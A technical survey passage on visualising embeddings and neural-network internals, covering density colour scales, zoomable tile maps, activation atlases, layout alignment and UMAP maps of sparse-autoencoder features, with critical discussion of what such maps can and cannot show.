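where s is the standard deviation of the positions along one axis. For their map of 63,000 abstracts of papers on language processing, this gives h = 0.16 s. If the dots roughly fill a square, h is then almost 5% of the map's width. Two equally large, tight clusters give separate peaks only when they are more than 2h apart, so the contours would merge any such pair closer than about 9% of the width. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide, that is 90 pixels.

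Silverman's rule assumes that the data form a single bell-shaped cloud, so a map with hundreds of clusters is usually better with a smaller bandwidth than the rule gives. Showing several bandwidths side by side is better still.

Bins and contours both show the density of dots on the map, which can be a poor guide to the density of the original vectors.

### Linear, logarithmic and rank-based colours

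Even when the counts are correct, the colour scale determines which differences a reader can see. Suppose 1,000 cells contain dots. Of these, 600 have 1 dot each, 300 have 30, 99 have 100, and one has 10,000. The table shows where these cells fall on each colour scale, from 0 (lightest) to 1 (darkest).

| Dots in the cell | Linear | Logarithmic | Rank (share of cells with fewer dots) |
|---|---|---|---|
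| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.003 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

When counts vary widely, a linear colour scale shows little besides the densest peak. It suits maps where the counts differ by a factor of ten or less, or where absolute numbers matter. A logarithmic scale gives equal steps to equal ratios, so going from 1 dot to 10 changes the colour as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, and some variation stays visible in both sparse and dense regions.

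A rank-based scale assigns most of its colours to the most common counts. It separates 1 from 30 clearly but makes 100 and 10,000 look nearly the same. This helps readers find faint structure in sparse areas but misleads them about how crowded a peak is.

A logarithmic scale seems the best default for a first survey, because the legend can still give actual counts. De Bodt and colleagues recommend choosing colours so that equal steps on any scale look equally large.

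Contours have the same problem. With ten equally spaced levels, a cluster whose peak is less than a tenth as high as the tallest one gets no contour. Using levels that are each double the previous one would show it.

### Tiles and quadtrees

A browser can't load a billion dots at once, so map viewers divide large maps into tiles. A quadtree splits the map into four equal squares, splits each of those into four, and keeps splitting any square that has enough points. After ten rounds there can be about a million tiles. The viewer loads only the tiles that overlap the screen, at a depth that matches the zoom level.

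One common design stores a sample of the points in the top tile and the remaining points in the tiles below, so that zooming in adds dots. Deepscatter, a browser-based viewer, loads data on demand, and Wang and colleagues say it can handle maps on the scale of a billion points. But an overview that draws one point in a thousand will probably show no members of a group of 20. HSNE leaves out isolated points because few walks end at them, while a random sample misses small groups by chance. In both cases, readers can't conclude from the overview that something is absent from the data.

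WizMap labels each tile of its quadtree by merging all the texts in the tile into one long document and picking out its distinctive words, much as BERTopic does for clusters. It then merges each group of four tiles and repeats the calculation for the larger tile, adding up the existing word counts instead of counting again. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail took about 55 seconds on a MacBook Pro. For images or other data without words, the label is the item nearest to the centre of the tile's points.

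When the reader zooms in, WizMap switches to labels from smaller tiles. It places some permanently near the centres of dense contours and shows others when the cursor is nearby. This avoids covering the map with text, but it again favours dense regions.

Square tiles don't follow the shapes of clusters, so a tile border can run through the middle of a cluster, and a tile may contain parts of two unrelated clusters, whose words then mix in a single label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sensitive to tile size and suggest clustering as an alternative. Names from HDBSCAN clusters follow the groups on the map more closely, but they require computing the clusters first. Apple's Embedding Atlas and DataMapPlot, a Python library, can also show names on a map that readers zoom into.

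The largest example in the WizMap paper has 3.6 million points, representing 1.8 million prompts for an image generator and 1.8 million of the resulting images. The viewer runs entirely in the browser and starts drawing while the data are still loading. Wang and colleagues describe the zooming as smooth but give no frame rates. Their examples of people using the map are hypothetical, and they leave user studies to others.

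WizMap overlays the density contours of prompts and images, and one region, with portraits, was much denser for images than for prompts. Comparing the density of two groups at the same place is safer than comparing one group at two places, because any stretching of that part of the layout affects both groups similarly.

### What changes when the reader zooms

| Approach | What stays in place | Where new detail comes from |
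|---|---|---|
| Multiscale t-SNE | Every dot | Magnification only |
| HSNE | Nothing | A new layout of the selected region, with more points |
| HSNE with focus and context | Roughly the overall arrangement | A new layout of the whole map, with more points in the focus |
| HUMAP | Existing dots, almost exactly | New dots placed around the existing ones |
| Zoomable map | Every dot | Magnification, plus dots and labels that the overview left out |

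Magnifying a map can't correct its errors. Each dot keeps the same false neighbours at every zoom level, although a close-up with clear labels may look more trustworthy than the overview. WizMap's contours don't become more detailed either, because at 20 times magnification the screen covers only 10 by 10 positions of the grid on which the program computed them.

A new layout of only the selected points can correct some errors, because it doesn't have to fit in all the other points. But readers then have to work out how the new layout relates to the old one, and two people who opened different regions have no common map to refer to.

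For a published map of a large collection, fixed positions seem more important because readers can return to a place they remember, link to it and tell others where to look. A researcher studying one region in depth would do better to compute a separate layout from that region's original vectors and show it beside the map, with each point the same colour in both.

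## Maps of a network's activations

A reader can open the paragraph behind a dot on a map of Wikipedia, but a dot on a map of activations stands for several hundred numbers that mean nothing to a reader. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for image networks by replacing the dots with synthetic pictures.

### The activation atlas

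They studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won a 2014 competition to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The network applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of an image, so each layer outputs hundreds of activations per image, one for each position. Making an atlas of one layer takes five steps.

1. Run a million random training images through the network and keep one activation from each, at a random position away from the edges.
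2. Lay out the million vectors in two dimensions, usually with UMAP.
3. Draw a grid over the layout.
4. Average the original activations in each cell.
5. Synthesise an image for each average and draw it in the cell. Cells with more activations can be drawn larger.

The fifth step runs the network backwards. With v for the average and h for the activation that the current image produces, the program alters the image over many rounds to maximise

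$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}} = (h\cdot v)\cos^n\theta$$

where θ is the angle between h and v. The power n makes the angle count for more.

Each cell also has a label, the class it supports most. To estimate how much an activation raises a class's score, the program takes the dot product of the activation with the gradient of that score. It then averages these estimates over the cell. In early layers the estimated effects are tiny and the labels are fairly arbitrary.

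### Predictions from the atlas

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads gave way to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. Other regions showed text, people, and food arranged by colour. An early layer's atlas showed mostly textures, and the last layer's showed pictures close to the output classes. Sand and water were separate in the middle layer, where both supported the class "sandbar", but they had merged into one picture in the last layer.

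Carter and colleagues also compared pairs of classes. Among the activations that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one picture looked partly like a baseball, apparently because a baseball's red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. This suggested that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale would make the network classify the photograph as a great white shark. A small baseball had this effect, but a larger one changed the classification to "baseball".

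They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 images of the relevant class, with patches of random noise as a control. The patches changed the network's answer to the predicted class in about two images out of five, or one out of two when they used the best corner and size for each image. They had picked promising comparisons and tested only one network, and they say that not every picture in an atlas leads to a patch that works.

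The experiment is stronger evidence for the pictures and class labels than for the layout. The baseball prediction came from a comparison of two classes, where the horizontal axis showed the difference in support between the two and t-SNE set only the vertical positions. The prediction therefore didn't depend on distances or gaps on a UMAP map.

### What an average hides

Suppose one neuron responds to fur and another to water, and half of the activations in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), which no input in the cell produces, and the image synthesized from this average may well show an animal in water. Such mixed cells are probably common on a map that doesn't preserve most nearest-neighbour relationships.

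The average is also shorter than the vectors behind it, 2.8 instead of 4, but the picture doesn't show this. Multiplying v by a constant multiplies the objective by the same constant, so the best image stays the same. A cell full of unrelated activations can therefore get as crisp a picture as a cell of similar ones. A simple way to warn readers would be to scale each activation to length 1 before averaging and print the length of the average. That length is 1 when all the activations point the same way, 0.71 in the example, and about 0.1 for a hundred activations at right angles to one another.

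The size of the grid determines how many activations are averaged in each cell. Spreading a million activations evenly over a 20 by 20 grid puts 2,500 in each cell, so a group of 50 that falls in one cell contributes 2% of the average. On a 100 by 100 grid, the same group could make up half of a cell. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong cell size can hide important features, and in some of their atlases the grid becomes finer as the reader zooms in. They also tried averaging over clusters from k-means and DBSCAN, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret. That judgement was subjective, and a picture that is easier to interpret may not represent the activations more accurately.

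### Can experts read the cells?

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists this question in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*. The team made atlases of UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole image. The team used t-SNE to map the summary vectors. For colorectal tissue, they used a 10-by-10 grid with about 800 images per cell.

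The pathologists named the tissue in each synthetic picture. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.58 on the atlas of nine colorectal tissues and 0.75 on real images, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Results for the cancer atlases varied much more.

| Set of cancers | Adenocarcinomas counted as one class | Every subtype separate |
|---|---|---|
| Five classes | 0.82 | 0.59 |
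| Eight classes | 0.30 | – |
| Eleven classes | 0.37 | 0.11 |

In the paper's abstract, agreement for coarse groupings of cancers is 0.82, but that figure holds only for the smallest set. Gustav and colleagues attribute the low values to real similarity between cancers, because pathologists also agree less about real images of similar cancers. But mixed cells would produce the same pattern, since similar cancers are the most likely to share a cell. Showing the pathologists a few real images from each cell would help separate the two explanations.

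Their method gives some evidence of which averages no image can produce. It minimises the squared distance between the average and the synthetic image's activation, so differences in length count as well as differences in direction. If the distance is still large after 8,192 rounds, the program has not found an image that produces the average, and an atlas could mark that cell.

### Crowding depends on the sample

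Larger cells in an atlas contain more activations, which is easy to read as a fact about the network. But the count also depends on which inputs the researchers chose. If a share π_c of the sample is of kind c, and the network spreads that kind with density ρ_c, the total density at x is

$$\rho(x) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\rho_c(x)$$

Only ρ_c depends on the network. Suppose a sample of 100,000 activations has 90,000 from street scenes and 10,000 from animals. A balanced sample would have 50,000 of each, so animals would go from roughly a tenth of the map to half of it, although the network is the same. This change happens before the layout method distorts density any further.

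ImageNet is an unrepresentative sample of the world. About 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a large dog region on an atlas is unsurprising. Few classes are about people, but people appear in so many of the photographs that they have their own region. Skin colour varies little in that region, and Carter and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training images.

The choice of positions within each photograph also affects the map. If a snorkel covers 5% of a photograph, a random position is 19 times as likely to fall on the background as on the snorkel. Keeping every position would create another problem, because neighbouring patches overlap and an activation's nearest neighbours could all come from the same photograph.

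A natural sample of text repeats common words many times. Roughly one English word in twenty is "the". Sampling each word in the vocabulary once would correct this, but it can change which positions in a text are sampled. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) fed single tokens to the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. Each token was therefore the first in its text, and the first token gets abnormally long activation vectors in the middle layers. Drawing a fixed number of occurrences of each token from ordinary text avoids this problem.

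A natural sample helps show what the network usually processes, while a balanced sample helps show what it can distinguish. One layout can do both if the program computes it from a balanced sample, then places a natural sample on it and uses colour to show the counts.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of arithmetic in the language model Qwen3, randomly removes points from its UMAP layout to reduce overlap in dense regions. Removing the same share of points everywhere preserves relative density, but removing a larger share from dense regions reduces the differences, so a caption needs to specify which method was used. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which maps how a model's predictions respond to changes in its parts, relies only on large-scale patterns, partly because UMAP evens out density.

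### Narrow and wide networks

An early follow-up, *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019), used atlases to compare two networks trained on the MNIST digits. One had 20 neurons in its next-to-last layer and the other had 2,048. Both classified 99.0% of the test images correctly, but the wide network's atlas had subclusters that the narrow network's lacked, such as 4s with a closed top and 7s with a crossing line.

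They then shifted the training digits sideways by each of the 28 possible amounts, wrapping them around the edge. On the map of the wide network, the digits formed rings, with the position on the ring matching the shift. The narrow network's map showed no clear rings. (The rings also depend on the sample, because every shift was included.)

The maps suggested that wide networks keep information they don't need for their task. To test this, Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks on one task, then retrained only the last layer on a second task. Wider networks did much better on the second task, although all did about equally well on the first. In one experiment, the first task was recognising shifts and the second was identifying digits. The narrow networks in that experiment were also deeper, to keep the number of parameters constant, so width wasn't the only difference. But wide networks also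 did better in a second experiment, which used photographs.

### Aligning one layout with another

Two atlases are hard to compare side by side because separate layouts put similar groups in unrelated places. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) addresses this by running the same images through the two layers being compared and rotating one layout to fit the other.

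They first reduced each layer to 15 dimensions with UMAP. In one layer of GoogLeNet, UMAP's loss improved until about eight dimensions, so a flat layout would have lost a good deal. Let X and Y hold the two sets of positions, with one row per image. The best rotation Q comes from a singular value decomposition:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2, \qquad X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top \;\Rightarrow\; Q = UV^\top$$

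This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Q can rotate or reflect the layout but not stretch it. Suppose four images are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one layout, and at (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the other. Then

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 8\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Q is a quarter turn, and the two layouts fit exactly. Dividing the sum of the singular values, here 8 + 2, by the corresponding value for two identical layouts also gives a similarity score, which is 10/10 = 1 in this example. The viewer then shows the 15 dimensions as an animation that rotates both layouts together through many flat views.

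As Li and Scheidegger moved through the layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, photographs of dogs with people shifted from a cluster of photographs of people towards the other dog photographs. Photographs of people holding fish stayed apart from the other fish photographs until near the final layers. A middle layer of GoogLeNet and a middle layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, had a similarity of 0.81, with matching regions for dogs, food and vehicles, but only GoogLeNet grouped electronics, buildings and clothing into one cluster.

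That last difference needs a baseline, because UMAP layouts also vary from run to run. Aligning two runs of a single layer would show how much mismatch comes from UMAP alone. The choice of images also matters, since Li and Scheidegger found that another standard similarity score for the same pairs of layers changed with the class of images they used.

Newer tools align the layouts while computing them. *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) maps the vectors of one word in many sentences across the layers of BERT, a 2018 language model. One option is Aligned UMAP, which computes the layouts together and keeps each point near its position in neighbouring layers. For the word "post", Aligned UMAP produced distinct clusters in the early layers. However, nearly all the original vectors were very similar, and clustering them put almost all of them in a single group. Many points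 on the map were also in a different cluster from their true nearest neighbours. Readers could easily have mistaken the clusters on the map for different meanings of "post".

Several layers can share one layout without alignment if their vectors have comparable entries. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) describes each image patch by how strongly each of a fixed set of learned "core" tokens attends to it. It runs UMAP on several layers together and displays the three output dimensions as red, green and blue. Patches with similar colours in different layers therefore receive similar patterns of attention from the core tokens.

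*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) aligns graphs instead of points. It sorts the activations by length into overlapping bands, clusters each band with DBSCAN and links clusters that share an input, which produces a mapper graph. To compare two layers or models, it adds links between clusters in the two graphs that contain the same inputs, then lays out both graphs together. A reader can then see a cluster split in two as training continues. The clusters are computed from the original vectors, so they aren't artifacts of the layout. But both graphs use the same clustering settings, and the same distance threshold may be loose for one layer and strict for another unless the vectors are rescaled first.

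### Recent maps of language models

Text has no direct counterpart to the atlas's synthetic pictures, so researchers colour the dots by known properties or name groups of them in words. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to name clusters of activations from their tokens, the predicted next tokens and up to four example passages. The prompt includes a warning that the predicted tokens may not match the activations closely in early layers.

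Each block of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector. Ning and colleagues mapped these outputs from the middle blocks of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. The clearest pattern was that the attention outputs occupied different regions from the MLP outputs.

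They computed the UMAP layout from 100,000 randomly chosen vectors and placed 500,000 others on it. LLaMA's middle blocks had produced about 5.8 million vectors. The separation appeared in every run, but in three of the six LLaMA maps they show, a few stray points squeezed the rest into a smaller area. It also appeared with PCA, so UMAP didn't create it, although averaging over texts made the PCA picture cleaner. The meaning of the separation is less certain. Each component writes its output through its own weights, and a constant difference between the two components' outputs could be enough to separate them.

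Other maps compare how a network represents meaning at different layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) maps activations from the 28 layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the same reasoning problems in several languages. The languages form separate clusters in the early and late layers and mix in the middle ones. The researchers interpret this mixing as a more universal representation of meaning. Using the same problems in every language is a good design, because differences in subject can't explain the clusters. Still, mixing on a map doesn't show that a problem lies next to its own translation. Counting how often a vector's nearest neighbour in another language represents the same problem would test that directly.

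*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) mapped emotional content in three models and compared the layouts with human ratings of words. For each layer, the researchers tried 3 to 12 neighbours and kept the setting with the highest trustworthiness. The layouts matched the ratings significantly in 41 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 34 of LLaMA-3-70B and 10 of Mistral-7B. Positive, neutral and negative items formed fairly coherent groups, both in these layouts and in those made with multidimensional scaling. Agreement between two such different methods is better evidence than either map alone, but both start from the same distances, so any error in those distances would affect both maps.

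## Maps of sparse-autoencoder features

Each dot on a map of activations is one vector that a network produced from one input. A sparse-autoencoder feature is harder to place because it has two vectors, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. Researchers can create more vectors from a written description of the feature or a record of when it is active. Two features may be close when compared by one type of vector and far apart by another.

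### Which vectors to map

A feature's decoder direction is the column of W_dec that the autoencoder adds to the rebuilt activation when the feature is active, so two features with nearly the same decoder direction add nearly the same thing. The encoder direction, a row of W_enc, determines which activations make the feature active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the two directions across several families of autoencoders and finds median angles between 24 and 50 degrees. An angle of 50 degrees means a cosine of 0.64, so a map of encoder directions could look quite different from a map of decoder directions for the same features.

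A map can also use embedding vectors of the features' written descriptions. Such a map contains no direct information about the feature directions, and its quality also depends on the model that writes the descriptions and the model that turns them into vectors.

Another option is to compare when features are active. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and counted how often two features were active within the same block of 256 tokens. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation for yes-or-no data:

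$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}-n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, n₀₀ is the number in which neither is, and the other two count the blocks in which only one is. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and each feature is active in 100 of them. If they are both active in 50 blocks, φ is 0.44. If they are both active in 10, as two unrelated features would be on average, φ is 0. Two features can have a high φ without ever being active on the same token, as features for opening and closing brackets might.

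Placing features by their descriptions rather than their activity can greatly change which ones appear close together. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a map based on descriptions. A user found feature 6610, described as references to superhero characters, and then searched for other features that were active on the names "Superman" and "Batman". Three of these were far from 6610 on the map, in regions labelled technical, medical and scientific.

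The distance was a useful warning here. The user checked one of the three, feature 12945, and found that the passages activating it most were about many unrelated things. Its φ with feature 6610 over a large collection of texts would probably be low too, because feature 12945 is active in so many other places.

### Anthropic's neighbourhoods

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used UMAP to map the decoder directions of three autoencoders together. They had trained the autoencoders, which had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, on a one-layer language model. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing files as letters and digits. The middle one had three: one active mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text. The largest had many more. The researchers called this feature splitting. The base64 features from the different autoencoders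 formed a cluster on the map.

Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features from its middle layer. They explored small neighbourhoods of features, measuring closeness by the cosine between decoder directions. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge were features for other sights in San Francisco, Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Not every neighbourhood had clear clusters. Around a feature for inner conflict, one area concerned balancing trade-offs and another emotional struggle, with no clear boundary between them.

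Features in this model also split. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries had more "dead" features, which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so the number of live features grew less than the dictionary size.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | San Francisco features |
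|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The number of San Francisco features grew roughly in step with the number of live features, so the city's share of live features barely changed. This is a single example, which Templeton and colleagues chose to illustrate splitting, but it shows that eleven dots in one place need not mean San Francisco is eleven times as important to the model. The table also gives a reason to remove dead features before drawing a map, since they would make up nearly two thirds of the dots for the largest dictionary.

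### Why features split

One explanation for feature splitting is that the model itself has many similar features, packed closely together. A small dictionary has to cover several of them with one direction, while a larger dictionary can separate them.

The autoencoder may also invent combinations because they make its weights sparser. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, a for "red" and b for "square", and often sees red squares. With separate features, rebuilding a + b takes two active features whose weights add up to 2. A third feature in the direction (a + b)/√2 can rebuild the same sum alone with a weight of about 1.41, so the penalty is lower whether training penalises the number of active features or the sum of their weights. The new direction lies at 45 degrees to the other two, so a map would show three related features where the model has two. Li, Michaud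 and colleagues mention supporting work by Bart Bussmann and others, who trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions and used it to break features down into what appear to be more basic ones.

Features can also divide up a continuous quantity. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on points from a circle. Two numbers are enough to specify any of these points, but the autoencoders could slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc. If 100 features covered a circle evenly, neighbouring ones would be 3.6 degrees apart. On a map they would look like 100 closely related concepts, although the network represents a single quantity, such as the time of year.

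These three explanations are compatible. A two-dimensional map can't distinguish between them because each predicts that related features will be close together and that larger dictionaries will have more of them.

### What a crowded region means

Templeton and colleagues measured which concepts get their own feature. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was a little below 1 divided by the number of live features. A dictionary with a million live features should therefore cover concepts that occur about once per million tokens.

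Together with an assumption about word frequencies, this rule gives a rough estimate of how many dots a topic will have. Suppose the most common concept in a topic has frequency c, the second c/2, the third c/3 and so on, a pattern known as Zipf's law. With N live features, the r-th concept gets a feature if

$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{1}{N}, \qquad\text{so the topic has about } cN \text{ features.}$$

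If c is one in 10,000, the topic gets about 100 features from a dictionary with a million live features and about 1,200 from one with 12 million. Doubling either the dictionary's size or the topic's share of the training text doubles the topic's feature count. The estimate assumes that the model represents the topic's concepts in some way, but it doesn't otherwise depend on how well the model has learned the topic.

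An empty region is just as ambiguous, because the dictionary can lack features for things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The missing boroughs were presumably too rare in the training text. The model may also represent a borough by combining more general features, in which case no dot on the map would have that borough's name.

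UMAP evens out density, so the area a topic takes up on the map mostly reflects how many features it has, not how varied they are or how often they are active. Li, Michaud and colleagues use larger dots for features that are active more often, which at least separates common features from rare ones. Colouring each dot by the angle to its nearest neighbour in the original space would also help show which features have split, because these are likely to be unusually close together.

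### The Gemma and Llama maps

Hussein and colleagues used UMAP to map 16,384 Gemma Scope features. They coloured the map by hierarchical clustering, and a language model named the clusters. Readers can search for a feature or point at one to see its label. The main finding, that many features concern programming, fits the estimate above if the training text contains a lot of code. But the researchers don't say which vectors they used for the layout. If the positions come from decoder directions, features in the programming region add similar vectors to the activation. If the positions come from descriptions, the region may only show that the labels share words like "code".

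"Training data" can also mean either the text used to train the language model or the text used to train the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two because the texts were very similar. Goodfire's map of Llama 3.3 70B is more informative because the autoencoder was trained only on conversations with chatbots, while the language model was trained on a much broader range of text. Even so, the map has clusters for biomedicine, physics, programming, the sounds and letters of words, and names. It also has features for things found mainly in chat data, such as a model's knowledge cutoff date, which appears in every chat.

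Many of these chat and formatting features are isolated on the map. Goodfire suggests two reasons. Special tokens often have very long activation vectors, so their features might also be long, which would put them far from the rest. Or the model and the autoencoder may have memorised this text because it repeats so often, which could change how they represent it. The first reason is easy to test, because scaling every direction to length 1 would remove the gap if length caused it.

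Some gaps in the map exist because Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features, partly because they were dead and partly because they concerned harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crimes. The absence of such features is therefore not evidence about Llama itself. The map includes closely related features for types of behaviour, but Goodfire had not checked whether they affect the model differently.

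### Testing the groups without a map

Some researchers have looked for groups in the original vectors, where the layout can't create false clusters. Li, Michaud and colleagues grouped Gemma features by which ones activated together, without using their directions, then tested whether the groups also had similar decoder directions. When they divided the features into two groups, one contained features active mainly on code and mathematics, and the other contained features active on English text. When they used three groups, the English features split into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers.

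They tested the match by comparing these groups with groups computed from the directions alone, and by training a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance, respectively. The match is therefore not an accident, but these figures don't measure how close it is, because with 16,000 features even a loose match would be far above chance. The link between direction and joint activation was weaker in the first layer than in the middle one.

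The evidence for finer patterns was weaker. In an older kind of language model, the step from "man" to "woman" was supposed to be the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so that the four words formed a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for such shapes among features and found mostly noise. They then switched to activations and found that word length had distorted the shapes. The shapes became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate known groups. We would expect some improvement from such a method, and it doesn't show that the features themselves form parallelograms.

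*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) suggests that features often form groups, but that these groups are not always collections of separate concepts. It reports clusters of decoder directions from GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and the number of dimensions needed to hold 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 features per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. At the GPT-2 ratio, a cluster of ten features would vary mainly in about five dimensions, as if several features shared one larger structure.

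Even an unstructured cluster, with all its directions equally far apart, would have between 1.25 and 1.5 features per dimension at the 80% threshold rather than 1, assuming that the analysis subtracts the mean, as PCA normally does. The result for Mistral is therefore only modestly above this baseline, while the result for GPT-2 is harder to explain without structure in the clusters.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a stricter test, checking whether groups of features in Gemma 2 9B form a simplex. A simplex is a shape such as a triangle, and here its corners stand for distinct states and its interior for mixtures of them. In five of 13 promising clusters, position in the simplex helped with prediction on at least one part of the data, while none of the control clusters showed this. Only one cluster was also supported by steering, which means changing the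 activations and observing the effect on the model. A group of features that looks meaningful may well lack the structure someone sees in it, even when it was found without a map.

### Concept Explorer: a hierarchy of descriptions

A map of tens of thousands of features is hard to read even if all its groups are real. *Concept Explorer*, a tool by Marcílio-Jr and Eler, therefore uses HUMAP to build a hierarchy that readers can open region by region. For the SmolLM2 map, GPT-5 mini wrote feature descriptions from passages found in 1.7 million sentences, and an open embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors. Larger circles have more features below them in the hierarchy. Small or isolated circles may represent rare concepts.

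In one example, a circle on the middle level stood for 20 features. Opening it showed separate groups for programming symbols, placeholders, and marks that separate list items. In another example, a cluster for punctuation contained a rare feature for dashes.

The tool's "Markers" category shows how labelling can create a group. The prompt to GPT-5 mini put each active token inside double angle brackets. Of the 21 features listed in this category, 16 have descriptions about tokens inside double angle brackets. One is described as active on any bracketed token, whether "cold", "Climate" or a colon. Most likely, GPT-5 mini couldn't find a common meaning and described the prompt's markings instead. The embedding model then gave these descriptions similar vectors, and HUMAP correctly placed them together. Marcílio-Jr and Eler don't discuss this possibility. Describing the features again with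 a different marking would test it, and so would comparing their decoder directions.

The punctuation cluster has a milder problem. Most of its 17 listed features have descriptions about the ends of sentences. These features may be active in different contexts that a short description based on 16 passages doesn't capture, so a map based on descriptions can make split features look more alike than they are.

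The evaluation consists of this one use case. Marcílio-Jr and Eler claim that the tool reveals rare concepts that are "hard to identify with existing workflows", but they didn't compare it with any of those workflows. The website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists their paper for 2026 but doesn't show whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

### Curated concepts and overlapping balls

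Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, argue that because many features are hard to interpret, a researcher should start with a list of concepts and look only at the features that match them. They use two lists, one of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and one of 1,683 academic subjects. For each concept, their tool retrieves the features of Gemma 2 2B whose descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept. The features come from dictionaries of about 65,000 features for each of the model's 26 layers.

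The tool shows these features in a UMAP layout and in a ball mapper graph beside it. To build the graph, the tool chooses some features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each until the balls cover every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature.

Suppose the points 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 lie on a line and the radius is 1.5. A ball around 0 contains 0 and 1, a ball around 2 contains 1, 2 and 3, and a ball around 7 contains 7 and 8. The first two balls are linked because they share the point 1, and the third has no links. With a radius of 5, balls around 0 and 7 would cover all the points and would be linked because both contain 2 and 3. The graph comes from distances in the original space, so flattening can't distort it, but it depends on the radius. The tool reduces the radius by 10% at a time until no ball contains more than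 five features, which tends to produce many small nodes.

In one case, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but were not neighbours on the UMAP layout. The graph kept them in one node. Another node contained sugar, honey and bee, at the border between food and animals. On the UMAP layouts, everyday concepts formed two large clusters in the middle layers and merged again in later layers, while the graph showed several smaller clusters in the middle layers. Either pattern might be partly due to settings, because UMAP lays out each layer separately and the graph's radius adapts to the data.

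Yan, Liu and colleagues present examples but no user study. They acknowledge that the approach depends on the automatic descriptions. A feature about volcanoes with a poor description would not be retrieved, even if the graph represented its neighbours well. A list, like a search, also misses anything nobody thought to include.

### ConceptViz: starting from a query

ConceptViz starts with a single query. The tool suggests a clearer wording, compares it with the descriptions of 16,384 features in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and ranks the layers by how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches each contains. The user picks a layer and sees a UMAP map of its features, with the matches highlighted and clusters named at three levels of detail. The remaining views let the user check a feature by showing the passages on which it is active, its response to sentences the user types in, and how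 the model's output changes when the user strengthens or weakens the feature.

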